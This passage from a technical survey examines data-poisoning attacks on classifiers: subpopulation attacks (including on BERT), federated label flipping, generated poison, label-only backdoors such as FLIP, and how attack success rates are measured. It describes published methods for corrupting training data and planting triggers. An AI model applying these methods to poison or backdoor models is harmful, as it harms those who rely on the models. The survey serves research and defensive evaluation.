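Some attackers target a group that has no label of its own, such as pickup trucks or older people. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) defines such an attack with a *filter function*, which returns 1 for inputs in the group and 0 for all others. The attacker tries to raise the error rate on the group without changing it on other inputs.

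The attack targets one input if the filter selects only that input, and overall accuracy if it selects every input. An attack on a class is the special case in which the filter selects exactly the inputs of that class. Because the filter never receives the label, this works only when the input alone determines its class. That is true of clear photographs of trucks, but less true of tasks like predicting income from census data, where two people with identical records can belong to different classes.

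A targeted group can also include inputs from more than one class. In one experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, a model classified faces by gender, and the attacker targeted groups defined by age and race, which contained both men and women. To target a cluster instead, the attacker trains a similar network on similar data and clusters the inputs by that network's internal features.

The basic attack then adds new examples from the group, all with the same false label, without altering any inputs. The attack spares other examples only to the extent that the group is separate enough for the model to learn the false label for that group alone. The table shows results for clusters when the attacker added as many poisoned examples as the group had clean ones.

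| Task | Model | Accuracy lost in the five worst-hit clusters (points) | Accuracy lost elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small network | 32.7 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, all layers retrained | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| Gender from faces | VGG-16, last layer retrained | 13.2 | 0.3 |
| Gender from faces | VGG-16, all layers retrained | 38.5 | 2.9 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT, last layers retrained | 2.9 | 0.3 gained |
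| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT, all layers retrained | 12.9 | 0.5 |
| Income from census data | Small network | 34.3 | 1.4 |

VGG-16 and BERT are large networks, for images and text respectively, that their developers had already trained on other data. The losses are for the worst-hit clusters, out of 100 in most rows, so a typical cluster would lose less. The damage also depended on what the attacker knew. When Jagielski and colleagues built the CIFAR-10 clusters with a different type of network, the fully retrained VGG-16 lost 15.7 points instead of 61.6.

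They also tested whether optimising the poisoned images would help, using ten groups of faces. When only the last layer was retrained, plain flips lowered accuracy on the groups by 8.4 points on average. The single-step approximation increased the drop to 15.5 points, and influence functions increased it to 38.6, but they took 5.4 hours of computing per attack instead of 40 seconds. When all layers were retrained, the single-step approximation lowered accuracy less than plain flips did (18.2 points against 23.5), and influence functions were too slow to finish.

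This seems to contradict Zhao and Lao, whose edited images worked well on fully retrained networks. The results probably differ because Zhao and Lao edited their images using the weights from which retraining started, and retraining changed those weights only slightly. In the face experiment, the attackers had no access to the final model, and its weights changed much more. Optimised poison is tuned to one model, so its advantage shrinks as the trained model becomes less like that one.

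Jagielski and colleagues also prove that some learning methods can't resist such attacks. Suppose the data consists of $k$ separate groups and the learner labels each group using only that group's examples. Then for a training set of $n$ examples, some attack with at most $n/k$ poisoned examples will probably change the model. This is because the smallest group has no more than $n/k$ examples on average, so the poisoned examples can match or outnumber the clean ones. Real networks seem to fit this description only partly. Even with two poisoned examples for every clean one, no group in the experiments fell to zero accuracy, which suggests that examples from outside a group also affect how the model labels it.

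### Why some groups are easier to hit

That outside influence appears to explain much of the difference between groups. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (Rose, Suya and Evans, 2023) reports attacks on more than 12,000 groups in synthetic two-dimensional data and 2,736 in census data. For each group, the researchers looked for the smallest number of poisoned points that would make a linear classifier misclassify half the group. In one dataset with well-separated classes, that number ranged from about 5% to almost 36% of the size of the clean training set.

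A group was easier to attack when a model could get it wrong and still fit the clean data as a whole well. If such a model fits almost as well as the clean one, a little poison is enough to shift training toward it. If every model that errs on the group also errs on many of its neighbours, the correctly labelled neighbours counteract the poison. Neither the group's size nor the clean model's accuracy or loss on it predicted difficulty. Two groups of similar size, at similar distances from the boundary and both classified perfectly, differed by a factor of two in difficulty.

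In the attacks that Rose and colleagues used, the attacker chooses a wrong model and generates poison that steers training toward it. For one group, the attack needed 87 poisoned points when the chosen model fitted the rest of the data well and 647 when it fitted badly. Sparing other inputs therefore reduces the amount of poison needed and makes the attack harder to notice. The result may also help explain the heavy losses for trousers relabelled as dresses, although Rose and colleagues tested only linear models.

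Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, ran 1,626 poisoning experiments and found that larger models are more vulnerable. When a group had twice as many poisoned examples as clean ones, the largest models lost more accuracy on it than the smallest did: 89% more on census data, 45% more on internet comments and 22% more on celebrity photographs. Their explanation is that a large model has the capacity to learn a separate rule for a small group, even a false one, while a small model has to treat the group much like its neighbours.

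Model size made the most difference for medium-sized groups. On one group of 314 non-toxic comments annotated as being about Buddhists, the smallest text model lost 2 points and a larger one lost 82. The smallest groups were hard to poison in any model, with average losses of 4 points among the comments and 9 among the photographs. On the largest groups, all models lost about the same amount.

Rose and colleagues found no link between a group's size and its vulnerability, whereas Gupta and colleagues found in *Fragile Giants* that larger groups generally lost more accuracy. The results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Rose and colleagues counted the poisoned points needed for an attack on each group to succeed. Gupta and colleagues measured the accuracy each group lost when the amount of poison was proportional to its size, so larger groups also received more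 poisoned examples.

Very small groups resist poisoning, but a whole class is usually too large to benefit much from this. Even a rare class can be easy to attack, as the trucks were in *Poisoned Acoustics*. Within a class, some inputs will be harder than others to make the model misclassify. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) makes a similar point about attacks on single inputs, which vary widely in difficulty in ways that an average success rate doesn't show.

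### Choosing the destination class for effect

An attacker may not care which wrong label the victim class receives. A spammer, for instance, only needs the filter to label spam as something else. Sun, Ochiai and Sakuma (2022), in *Semi-Targeted Model Poisoning Attack on Federated Learning via Backward Error Analysis*, call this a semi-targeted attack. The feature-distance and gradient tests in Xie and colleagues' survey come from Sun, Ochiai and Sakuma's work.

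The simulation had 100 clients, one of them malicious, and ten clients took part in each round. Across three image datasets, the semi-targeted attack, which chooses the class with the closest features as the destination, had an average success rate of 51.5%. Plain flips, averaged over the possible destinations, reached 14.0%. The semi-targeted attack also rescaled the malicious client's update to look normal in size, but rescaling without choosing the destination reached only 18.5%, so the choice accounts for most of the gain. With ten malicious clients, the gap was smaller, with success rates of 84.7% for the semi-targeted attack and 65.7% for plain flips. These rates are the highest within 50 rounds, so they don't show whether the damage lasted.

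The gradient test, which needs only examples of the victim class, was less reliable. On pictures of clothing, it reached 90.0% with five malicious clients but only 3.7% with one, which was worse than plain flips. Sun and colleagues also used only one victim class per dataset. Feature distance may be a better guide to vulnerable pairs than the clean model's mistakes, but three victim classes are too few to be sure.

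*Partner in Crime* (2024) describes an attack that uses other classes, as well as the victim and destination classes, to break down the boundary between those two in the model's internal features.

### PoiCGAN: generating the poison

*PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) generates new images for malicious clients to train on, instead of relabelling existing ones. It adapts a conditional generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns random noise and a requested label into an image, and the discriminator predicts whether an image is real and matches its label. Normally, a generator given the label "car" learns to produce images of cars.

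Liu and colleagues change the discriminator's training so that real images of the victim class paired with the destination label count as genuine. The generator therefore learns to produce images that resemble the victim class when given the destination label, so each of these images is already mislabeled.

The attack works best when the generated images are imperfect imitations. In a test on photographs of textures, the success rate rose and then fell as the generator trained for longer. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to the images becoming so realistic that the attack amounted to plain label flipping, which conflicts more with what the model learns from honest clients. They chose to train the generator for 200 rounds.

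The main experiments used three industrial tasks: classifying defects in steel, faults in power-line equipment, and textures of materials. Eight of 20 clients were malicious and trained only on poisoned images from round 50 to round 200. Liu and colleagues compared PoiCGAN with the label flipping of Tolpegin and colleagues, the semi-targeted attack, and an attack that directly manipulates model updates while making them resemble honest ones.

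PoiCGAN's average success rate was 83.97%, 15.57 to 30.8 points higher than the other attacks' rates. The paper's abstract describes 83.97% as the improvement over the baselines, but the results show that it is the success rate.

Under PoiCGAN, accuracy on the main task averaged 85.13%, about 8.9 points lower than without an attack. The other attacks lowered it by more than 20 points on average. Much of PoiCGAN's 8.9-point drop may come from the victim class itself, because accuracy is measured over all test images. With six equally common classes, cutting one class's recall from 100% to 16% would lower overall accuracy by 14 points without harming any other class. Drops of more than 20 points are too large to explain this way, so the other attacks must have harmed more than the victim class.

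The test sets were small, however. In a further experiment with a defence on the power-line task, the four attacks had success rates of 8.7%, 13.0%, 8.7% and 56.5%. These rates match 2, 3, 2 and 13 images out of 23, and one category in that dataset has exactly 23 test images. If that was the victim class, a single image changes the success rate by more than four points. PoiCGAN was still well ahead, but the exact margins deserve little weight. The share of malicious clients was also very high, at 40%.

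### Blocking the clients that hold a class

An attacker can also suppress a class without poisoning any data. In the experiment with circles and donuts, the damage depended on who held the circles. *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Severi, Jagielski and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who exploits the same dependence by interrupting network traffic. If only a few clients hold examples of a class, blocking their updates keeps the shared model from learning that class.

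The attacker first has to find those clients. If traffic is encrypted, the attacker can see which clients take part in a round but not what they send. But the attacker can also join as an ordinary client and receive the shared model each round. If the model repeatedly improves on the victim class after rounds that include a particular client, that client probably holds examples of the class.

One experiment used encyclopedia articles in 14 categories, with 15 of 60 clients holding the victim class. Under encryption, blocking five clients suspected of holding that class lowered accuracy on it from 53% to 6%, while blocking five at random left it at 54%. Handwritten digits were much harder to attack because the attacker identified fewer of the right clients. With 15 of 100 clients holding the victim digit, blocking five lowered accuracy on that digit only from 80% to 78%. Across the encrypted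 experiments, overall accuracy fell by about 1% on average.

Attackers can also block honest clients to compensate for limits on poisoning. Many servers cap the size of each client's update, which weakens attackers who exaggerate theirs. With such a cap and unencrypted traffic, Severi and colleagues lowered accuracy on the digit 0 from 80% to 66% with seven poisoning clients, to 59% by blocking seven honest clients, and to 40% by doing both.

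## How class suppression differs from a backdoor with a trigger

Class suppression requires no further action from the attacker once the model is in use, whereas a backdoor attacker must add the trigger to each input they want the model to misclassify. Anyone who tests the model on correctly labelled examples of the suppressed class will see the drop in accuracy, but a backdoor may not show up in tests on clean data.

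| | Flip attack on one class | Backdoor with a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the training data | False labels on victim-class examples, inputs unchanged | Usually a trigger on some inputs, with or without a false label |
| Attacker's work at test time | None | Adding the trigger to an input |
| Inputs that fail | Ordinary victim-class inputs, for every user | Inputs with the trigger, from one class or from all |
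| Result on a clean test set | Low recall for the victim class | Ideally no change |

### Why a trigger can leave clean inputs alone

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, define a backdoor's goals as two error rates that the attacker wants to keep low. In slightly simplified notation, they are

$$\Pr[f(x)\neq y]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Pr[f(T(x))\neq d]$$

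where $f(x)$ is the class that the model predicts for input $x$, $y$ is the true class, $T(x)$ is the same input with the trigger added, and $d$ is the destination class. The model should be right about clean inputs and answer $d$ whenever the trigger is present. An attacker who wants to suppress a class $v$ instead wants $\Pr[f(x)=d \mid y=v]$ to be high. That goal involves no trigger, and it conflicts directly with accuracy on clean inputs.

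*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes the standard recipe as stamping a small patch in a consistent place on a small fraction of the training images and relabeling them. A small fraction is enough because the threshold depends on the share of false labels among similar inputs. If an attacker stamps 1% of the trucks and relabels them as cars, the patch separates the falsely labeled trucks from the correctly labeled ones, so a network that can detect the patch can fit both groups. In a Flip attack, by contrast, similar trucks have contradictory labels.

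Some backdoors need no false labels. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) distinguishes *dirty-label* attacks, which add the trigger to examples of other classes and relabel them, from *clean-label* attacks, which add it only to examples that already belong to the destination class. Clean-label attacks are generally thought to be harder to carry out, because the content of each example already fits its label and the network relies less on the trigger. They are also harder to detect, because they create no mislabelled examples, such as a hateful post labelled as harmless, that an inspector might notice.

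*Checkerboard* (2026) reports a clean-label attack with a success rate of over 83% on IN-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and no loss of clean accuracy. The attack altered 0.4% of the training images, which is 40% of the destination class if the classes are equally large.

Yu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a clean-label backdoor can reduce accuracy on clean inputs. If the attacker stamps the trigger on a share $\alpha$ of the destination class, the network's error on clean inputs is, with high probability, at most $(4-2\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ times its error on the poisoned training data, plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. With 40% stamped, the factor is about 5.3. A network that fits its poisoned data almost perfectly should therefore also do well on clean inputs, given enough data. That term also grows with the network's width and depth, so the bound is probably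 too loose to be useful for any particular large network.

### Relabelled 7s and stamped 4s

In *DART*, Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2024) ran both kinds of attack on the same decentralised federated learning system, which had no server. Each of the ten nodes trained a model on its own data, exchanged models with its neighbours and combined the models it received with its own. The nodes held equal, evenly mixed shares of the data, and training lasted ten rounds.

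In the Flip attack, malicious nodes relabelled all their 7s as 4s. In the backdoor attack, they stamped a ten-by-ten-pixel X in the top right corner of images already labelled 4 and left the labels unchanged. This clean-label backdoor should make the model classify any image with the X as a 4, whatever its class.

The two success rates count different images. For the Flip attack, the rate is the share of all 7s that the model classifies as 4s. For the backdoor, it is

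$$\frac{\text{images of other classes classified as 4}}{\text{all images} - \text{4s classified as 4}}$$

measured on stamped images. A rate of 50% therefore means about half of one class in the Flip attack, but about half of nine classes in the backdoor attack. The table gives the averages over honest nodes when every node was connected to every other and none used a defence.

| Malicious nodes | Flip: digits | Flip: clothing | Flip: CIFAR-10 | Backdoor: digits | Backdoor: clothing | Backdoor: CIFAR-10 |
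|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 22.7% | 12.3% | 2.6% |
| 30% | 25.5% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 77.2% | 65.2% | 38.3% |
| 50% | 74.9% | 6.2% | 18.7% | 87.8% | 62.7% | 46.7% |
| 70% | 76.5% | 49.8% | 41.0% | 93.1% | 70.8% | 60.2% |
| 90% | 78.8% | 65.9% | 47.5% | 83.1% | 72.1% | 71.6% |

The backdoor worked with far fewer malicious nodes than class suppression did. This is probably because honest nodes hold correctly labelled 7s, which counteract the relabelled ones, but they hold no images with an X, so nothing in their data counteracts the link between the X and the label 4.

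Feng and colleagues conclude that the Flip attack needs at least half the nodes to match the backdoor's effect with a little over 30%. Their figures support this for the digits, but not for the other datasets, where the Flip attack was still weak at 50%. Labels 7 and 4 are sneakers and coats in the clothing dataset, and horses and deer in CIFAR-10. Sneakers look nothing like coats, and the attack on them had almost no effect until more than half were relabelled, as the threshold formula predicts for classes that are easy to tell apart. The attack on the digits worked with fewer relabelled examples than the formula allows, as it did on the swapped digits in *AntiFLipper*.

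The formula also predicts that honest nodes will lose the class completely when 90% of the 7s are relabelled, but they didn't. Training on their own correct labels between exchanges may have protected them. The 90% figures come from the only honest node among the ten, so small differences in that row mean little.

Both attacks generally did more damage when nodes had fewer neighbours. With half the nodes malicious, the Flip attack on digits succeeded 74.9% of the time in the fully connected network, 81.9% in a ring and 93.7% in a star, where nodes connect only through a central one. The backdoor succeeded 87.8%, 95.8% and 95.0% of the time in the same three networks. If a node has only two neighbours, both may be malicious, whereas a node with nine averages the bad models with more good ones.

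Feng and colleagues also report that neither attack significantly lowered the overall F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, even with 90% of nodes malicious. A backdoor is meant to leave that score intact. For the Flip attack on digits, the claim understates the damage, because misreading 79% of the 7s should lower overall accuracy by about eight points. The backdoor may also make the model worse at recognizing ordinary 4s. If the malicious nodes stamped every 4 they held, as the description suggests, they never trained on a clean one, so an evaluator should also check the recall of clean 4s.

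### FLIP: a backdoor made only of false labels

In the backdoors above, the trigger appears in the training images. FLIP, the method in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, plants a backdoor by changing only the labels. This makes it resemble a Flip attack, but its purpose is to make the model misclassify images that carry a trigger.

The attacker first trains a model with an ordinary backdoor, using stamped and relabelled images, and records how its parameters change during training. The attacker then searches for labels on the *unaltered* images that would move a model's parameters in nearly the same direction. This produces a fractional label for each image, such as 70% truck and 30% deer. Finally, the attacker changes only the labels for which the search most strongly favours a wrong class. Someone who trains on the resulting labels gets a model that behaves much like the attacker's.

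In the main experiment, the victim class was trucks, the destination class was deer, and the trigger was a faint wave pattern across the whole image. Changing 1,000 of the 50,000 training labels in CIFAR-10 (2%) made a network classify 99.4% of trucks with the trigger as deer. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.7 percentage points, from 92.38% to 90.68%. The abstract gives this drop as 1.8%, which is relative to the original accuracy.

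The choice of labels matters greatly. The table compares FLIP with an ordinary Flip attack, which relabels randomly chosen trucks as deer.

| Labels changed | Random trucks: triggered trucks called deer | Random trucks: clean accuracy | FLIP: triggered trucks called deer | FLIP: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7.7% | 91.71% | 87.2% | 91.73% |
| 1,000 | 16.2% | 90.95% | 99.4% | 90.68% |
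| 1,500 | 23.0% | 90.04% | 99.8% | 89.87% |
| 5,000 | 94.9% | 82.97% | not tested | not tested |

The last row shows class suppression, though it looks like a successful backdoor. The attacker had relabelled all 5,000 trucks in the training set. Clean accuracy fell by 9.4 points, about the drop expected if the model misclassified nearly every truck, since trucks make up a tenth of the test set. The model classified trucks as deer whether or not they had the trigger.

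Choosing the images that most resemble the trigger, pixel by pixel, worked hardly better than choosing at random, with a success rate of 17.9% using 1,000 labels. FLIP must therefore exploit some less obvious relation between the images and the trigger. Its success also depends on the trigger, and one made of three altered pixels reached only 29.9% with 1,500 labels.

Attackers who supply a model's outputs as labels, as in knowledge distillation, can use the fractional labels directly. When a teacher model had an ordinary backdoor and its student was trained on clean images, the trigger worked on the student only 0.2% of the time. A variant called softFLIP, which uses fractional labels, raised that rate to 86.1% and lowered clean accuracy by about 0.4 points.

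### How much the victim class loses

In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured FLIP's side effects by class. Accuracy fell by 1.7% on average over the ten classes of CIFAR-10, but by 13.3% for the victim class. If these are percentage points, the victim class accounts for nearly four-fifths of the total drop.

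This is roughly what one would expect, given where the false labels go. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, which reproduced FLIP with the wave trigger, reports that 1,297 of the 1,500 changed labels were on trucks, so about a quarter of all trucks were mislabeled. FLIP thus includes a partial Flip attack on the class whose triggered images it targets.

A label-only attacker also has to rely on features that already occur in ordinary images. If the model learns to associate one of those features with "deer", it may also misclassify clean images of trucks that have it. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in another label-only backdoor, which targeted images that can have several labels. A standard accuracy score for such tasks fell by about 2% overall, but by around 20% for the victim class.

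Xu and colleagues propose a rival to FLIP that finds features that vary within every class, such as colour, and uses them as the trigger. They report an average accuracy loss of 0.2%, and at most 0.5% in any class, when 0.1% of the labels outside the destination class are changed. They had an interest in making FLIP look bad, but their figure for its victim class agrees with the count of false labels and with FLIP's own overall loss.

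### Does FLIP work on a different network?

With 1,500 labels changed, the evidence is mixed on whether FLIP is robust when the victim trains a different kind of network from the one the attacker used to design the labels. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* describes it as robust in this case.

| Network used to design the labels | Network trained on them | Triggered trucks called deer |
|---|---|---|
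| ResNet-32 | ResNet-32 | 99.8% |
| ResNet-32 | ResNet-18 | 98.0% |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | 82.4% |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-32 | 95.2% |
| VGG-19 | VGG-19 | 69.5% |
| ResNet-32 | VGG-19 | 63.0% |
| Small ResNet | Pretrained vision transformer, last layer retrained | 40% |

Labels designed for ResNet-32 worked better on ResNet-18 than labels designed for ResNet-18 itself, but these networks are closely related. VGG-19 was hard to attack even with labels designed for it, and the vision transformer, the least similar network, was the hardest to attack. The paper also describes the 98.0% result as achieved with almost no loss of clean accuracy, although ResNet-18 lost 2.3 points compared with training on clean labels.

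Xu and colleagues are much more critical of FLIP. In their tests, its success rate was 86.3% on a network similar to the attacker's, but it failed on every other type, reaching only 3.4% on a vision transformer. They call the attack impractical because an attacker is unlikely to know what network the victim will train.

Part of the disagreement may come from the experiments' different goals. Xu and colleagues tried to get triggered images from all nine other classes classified as a single class, while the transfer tests in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* tried to redirect only trucks. The broader goal is harder, though the same paper reports 95.6% success at it on a matching network with 3% of labels changed. Neither paper tests the narrower goal on the wide range of networks that Xu and colleagues used. Until someone does, it seems fair to say that FLIP transfers well between similar networks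 and that its success on very different ones is doubtful.

FLIP needed access to a lot of the victim's data in both papers' tests. In its original test with 1,500 labels, it reached 21.8% with access to 20% of the training images and 92.4% with access to 60%. Xu and colleagues measured 20.4% with access to 10%. An annotator who sees only a small batch would therefore have trouble using FLIP, even with the right network.

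### Testing with and without the trigger

Since FLIP and a Flip attack both change only labels, an evaluator can't tell them apart from the kind of change in the training data. The trained model's errors are more informative. The evaluator takes correctly labelled test examples of the victim class $v$ and measures how often the model assigns them to the destination class $d$, first as they are and then with the trigger added:

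$$a=\Pr[f(x)=d\mid y=v],\qquad b=\Pr[f(T(x))=d\mid y=v]$$

| Without the trigger ($a$) | With the trigger ($b$) | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | About equally high | Class suppression |
| Low | High | Backdoor |
| Somewhat raised | Much higher | Backdoor that also damages the class |
| Low | Low | No sign of either attack with this trigger |

The two rates were equal in *Poisoned Acoustics*, where an intended backdoor had turned into a plain Flip attack. FLIP with 1,000 changed labels belongs in the third row. Its overall accuracy fell by 1.7 points, which would lower truck recall by 17 points if the whole loss fell on trucks, and not every misclassified truck is labeled a deer. With the trigger, 99.4% of trucks were classified as deer. Some suppression clearly took place, but far too little to explain that rate.

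A high $b$ isn't enough to prove that the model learned a backdoor, because the trigger might make an image hard to read for any model. A patch that covers a truck's cargo area could make it look like a car. The evaluator should therefore repeat both measurements on a model trained on clean data. If $a_0$ and $b_0$ are the rates for that model, the effect of the trigger that comes from poisoning is

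$$(b-a)-(b_0-a_0)$$

*Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (2026) includes part of this control. It compares how a clean and a poisoned model classify recordings that contain the trigger, a sound made with a text-to-speech system. The trigger hardly changed the clean model's decisions, so it was not disruptive in itself, but the poisoned model got nearly all the emotions wrong.

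Comparison with a clean model matters most when the two classes are similar. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* found that a model trained on clean labels classified 6.1% of triggered dog images as cats, but only 0.1% of triggered truck images as deer. A 6% rate would therefore be normal for dogs but suspicious for trucks.

For a backdoor meant to affect every class, like the stamped X, the evaluator should test each class except the destination separately. Averaging the results could combine a class that the model misclassifies even without the trigger with others that it misclassifies only when the trigger is present.

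The test also requires the trigger. Researchers who study a published attack have it, but someone checking a model from an outside supplier usually doesn't. That person can still detect a suppressed class by measuring $a$ and comparing it with a clean model's rate, but a normal value of $a$ doesn't rule out a backdoor.

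## What a reported success rate counts

Papers on poisoning often report an attack's result as a single percentage, the *attack success rate* (ASR). It is the share of test examples in a chosen set on which the model makes the error the attacker wanted. Papers differ on which examples belong in the set and which errors count, and some subtract the mistakes that a model trained on clean data also makes.

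Suppose an evaluator shows the same 1,000 victim-class images to two models, one trained on clean data and one on poisoned data.

| Model | Correct | Predicted as destination class | Predicted as another wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 800 | 120 | 80 |
| Poisoned | 300 | 600 | 100 |

Depending on the definition, this attack scores 60%, 70%, 48 points or 50 points.

### Counting the poisoned model's errors

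Let $f_0$ be the clean model and $f_p$ the poisoned one, with $v$ and $d$ for the victim and destination classes. The usual definition for a Flip attack is the share of victim examples that the poisoned model assigns to the destination class, or the *destination rate*:

$$\Pr[f_p(x)=d\mid y=v]=\frac{600}{1000}=60\%$$

Liu and colleagues use this formula for PoiCGAN, as do *Poisoned Acoustics* and Perifanis and Pavlidis. An attacker who only wants the victim class to fail, whatever the wrong answer, would count every error:

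$$\Pr[f_p(x)\neq v\mid y=v]=\frac{700}{1000}=70\%$$

This *error rate* is 100% minus the recall of the victim class. When there are only two classes, it equals the destination rate, so the 38.7% of network attacks that Ajmal and colleagues' quantum classifier missed can be reported as either rate.

For a backdoor, the usual rate covers examples from every class except the destination, after the evaluator has added the trigger $T$:

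$$\Pr[f_p(T(x))=d\mid y\neq d]$$

This rate can't be calculated for the worked example because it involves no trigger. Perifanis and Pavlidis use both definitions in one paper, calculating the attack success rate (ASR) over 500 ordinary circles for label flipping and over 4,500 triggered sketches from nine classes for the backdoor.

Some backdoor papers calculate the success rate over only one class. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026), the attacker wants the model to classify recordings from one class, which contains 25 different words, as "left". The success rate is the share of recordings from that class that the model classifies as "left". A trigger that worked on 90% of one class and on nothing else would score 90% by this definition, but only 10% if the rate were calculated over nine equally common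 classes.

### Subtracting the clean model's errors

The clean model in the example already mistook 120 images for the destination class. An attack that had no effect whatsoever would therefore have a destination rate of 12% and an error rate of 20%. Subtracting the clean model's figures leaves the part that the poison caused:

$$\Pr[f_p(x)=d\mid y=v]-\Pr[f_0(x)=d\mid y=v]=60\%-12\%=48\text{ points}$$

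$$\Pr[f_0(x)=v\mid y=v]-\Pr[f_p(x)=v\mid y=v]=80\%-30\%=50\text{ points}$$

The second formula gives the loss of recall. Its result is two points larger because the poisoned model also assigns 20 more images to other wrong classes.

As with a backdoor, correcting for the clean model's mistakes matters most when the two classes look alike. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, the clean model makes enough mistakes that an attack with no effect would have a success rate of 20% for dogs relabelled as cats, but only 1.6% for airplanes relabelled as birds. Ranking pairs of classes by their uncorrected rates will therefore make similar pairs look vulnerable even where the poison did little.

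The error rate has the same problem. When 30% of clients were malicious in that experiment, the model misclassified 80.3% of dogs, but the clean model had already misclassified about 31%. The attack therefore lowered dog recall by 49.5 points, to 19.7%.

*Pop Goes the Verifier* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in a system that checks whether a recorded voice comes from a live speaker. The model trained on clean data detected only 39.04% of fake recordings. After an attack added popping sounds to the fake recordings used for training, the model detected 4.12%. Its error rate on fakes was therefore almost 96%, although the attack had lowered recall by only about 35 percentage points.

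The same paper calls label flipping ineffective because relabelling 20% of the fakes lowered overall accuracy only from 37.52% to 37.21%. It attributes the small drop to the classifier's regularisation. But the classifier was already less accurate than a coin toss at telling real from fake, so the result is weak evidence of how a working detector would respond.

A poisoned model should be compared with a clean model that has the same architecture and training schedule and was selected in the same way. Ajmal and colleagues' clean classifier had a mean accuracy of 85.5% over five random starting points, but the run that did best on validation data reached 92.2%. Comparing the average poisoned model with that best clean run, instead of with the clean average, would add 6.7 percentage points to the apparent damage.

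*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* makes a similar correction for a different kind of attack, which alters inputs after training. It takes the attack's success rate and subtracts the rate at which random noise of the same size changes the model's predictions. In one setting, the optimised alterations beat random noise by only 0.6 points, so a high raw rate there mostly reflected how easily any alteration changed the model's predictions.

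That experiment also counts only inputs that the model classified correctly before the alteration. Applied to poisoning, the same rule would give another rate, the share of the 800 previously correct images that the poisoned model gets wrong. The totals in the worked example only narrow this rate to a range, from 62.5% if all 300 images that the poisoned model got right were among those 800, to 87.5% if the 300 included all 200 images that the clean model got wrong. The evaluator has to compare the two models' results image by image to calculate the exact rate.

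### Change-from-target and its sign

Zhao and Lao build the correction into their metrics. Their *change-from-target* (CFT) rate for a class $k$ with $N_k$ test images is, in slightly simplified notation,

$$\text{CFT}(k)=\frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}\big(\mathbf{1}[f_p(x_i)=k]-\mathbf{1}[f_0(x_i)=k]\big)$$

In the example this is $(300-800)/1000$, or −50 points. As printed, the formula gives a negative number when a class loses accuracy. But Zhao and Lao report +51.14% for the truck class they attacked, and they treat negative values as improvements. Their reported results therefore have the opposite sign from their formula, so a positive CFT in those results means a loss of recall.

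They also point out that CFT can't exceed the clean model's accuracy on the victim class. In the example, an attack can lower recall by at most 80 points. A loss of 50 points is 62.5% of that maximum, so the same result could be described as a "50-point drop" or a "62.5% drop".

Their other metric, *change-to-target* (CTT), is the increase in the share of images assigned to a chosen class. For the victim class in the example, it equals the corrected destination rate of 48 points. But Zhao and Lao designed CTT for attacks that push all images into one class, so the overall figure averages over every class except the destination. If the example had ten equally common classes and only the victim class changed, the overall CTT would be 5.3 points.

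### Target damage and collateral damage

Jagielski and colleagues need a measure that also works for groups without a label of their own. With $g$ for the filter function that selects the group, they define

$$\text{target damage}=\Pr[f_p(x)\neq y\mid g(x)=1]-\Pr[f_0(x)\neq y\mid g(x)=1]$$

$$\text{collateral damage}=\Pr[f_p(x)\neq y\mid g(x)=0]-\Pr[f_0(x)\neq y\mid g(x)=0]$$

When the group is the whole victim class, target damage is the drop in that class's recall, which is 50 points in the example. Collateral damage depends on the other classes, which the example does not include.

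Even with these definitions, it is easy to confuse an error rate with an increase in error. In the summary of their contributions, Jagielski and colleagues report a classification error of 74% for one group of CIFAR-10 images and an *increase* in error of 50% for a group of faces. Only the second figure excludes the clean model's error.

Collateral damage is averaged over the non-target classes, so gains in one class can hide losses in another. In Zhao and Lao's attack on trucks, the average loss across the other nine classes was less than half a point, although deer lost more than five. The gain for airplanes offset more than half of the losses elsewhere. Reporting the largest loss alongside the average, and listing the destination class separately, would better show whether the attack spared the other classes.

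### Success as yes or no

Since Rose and colleagues count the poison needed for an attack to succeed, they have to define success as a yes or no. They fix a threshold $r$ and require the poisoned model to give the wrong label $d$ to at least that share of the group $G$:

$$\Pr[f_p(x)=d\mid x\in G]\ge r$$

They set $r$ at 50% because a few outliers often determined the difficulty when every member of the group had to fail. The attack in the worked example would succeed at this threshold and fail at 65%.

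In their results, a *low* number means an effective attack. They exclude groups where the clean model already reaches the threshold but don't otherwise correct for its errors. A group with 45% errors before the attack needs only five more percentage points to reach the 50% threshold, whereas a group with none needs fifty.

Attacks on single images also succeed or fail outright. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (Souri, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) reports a "poison success" rate for such attacks next to an ASR for backdoors. With 50 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, the poison success rate is 70% and the ASR is 47.71%. These figures don't show that the single-image attack is stronger, because the 70% is a share of attempts, each aimed at one chosen image, while the 47.71% is a share of test images with a trigger. All the poison success rates in that comparison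 are multiples of 10%, as one would expect from ten attempts.

### How much poison the rate cost

A success rate means little without the amount of poison behind it, and papers state that amount in incompatible ways. If $\pi_v$ is the victim class's share of the training set, then for a Flip attack

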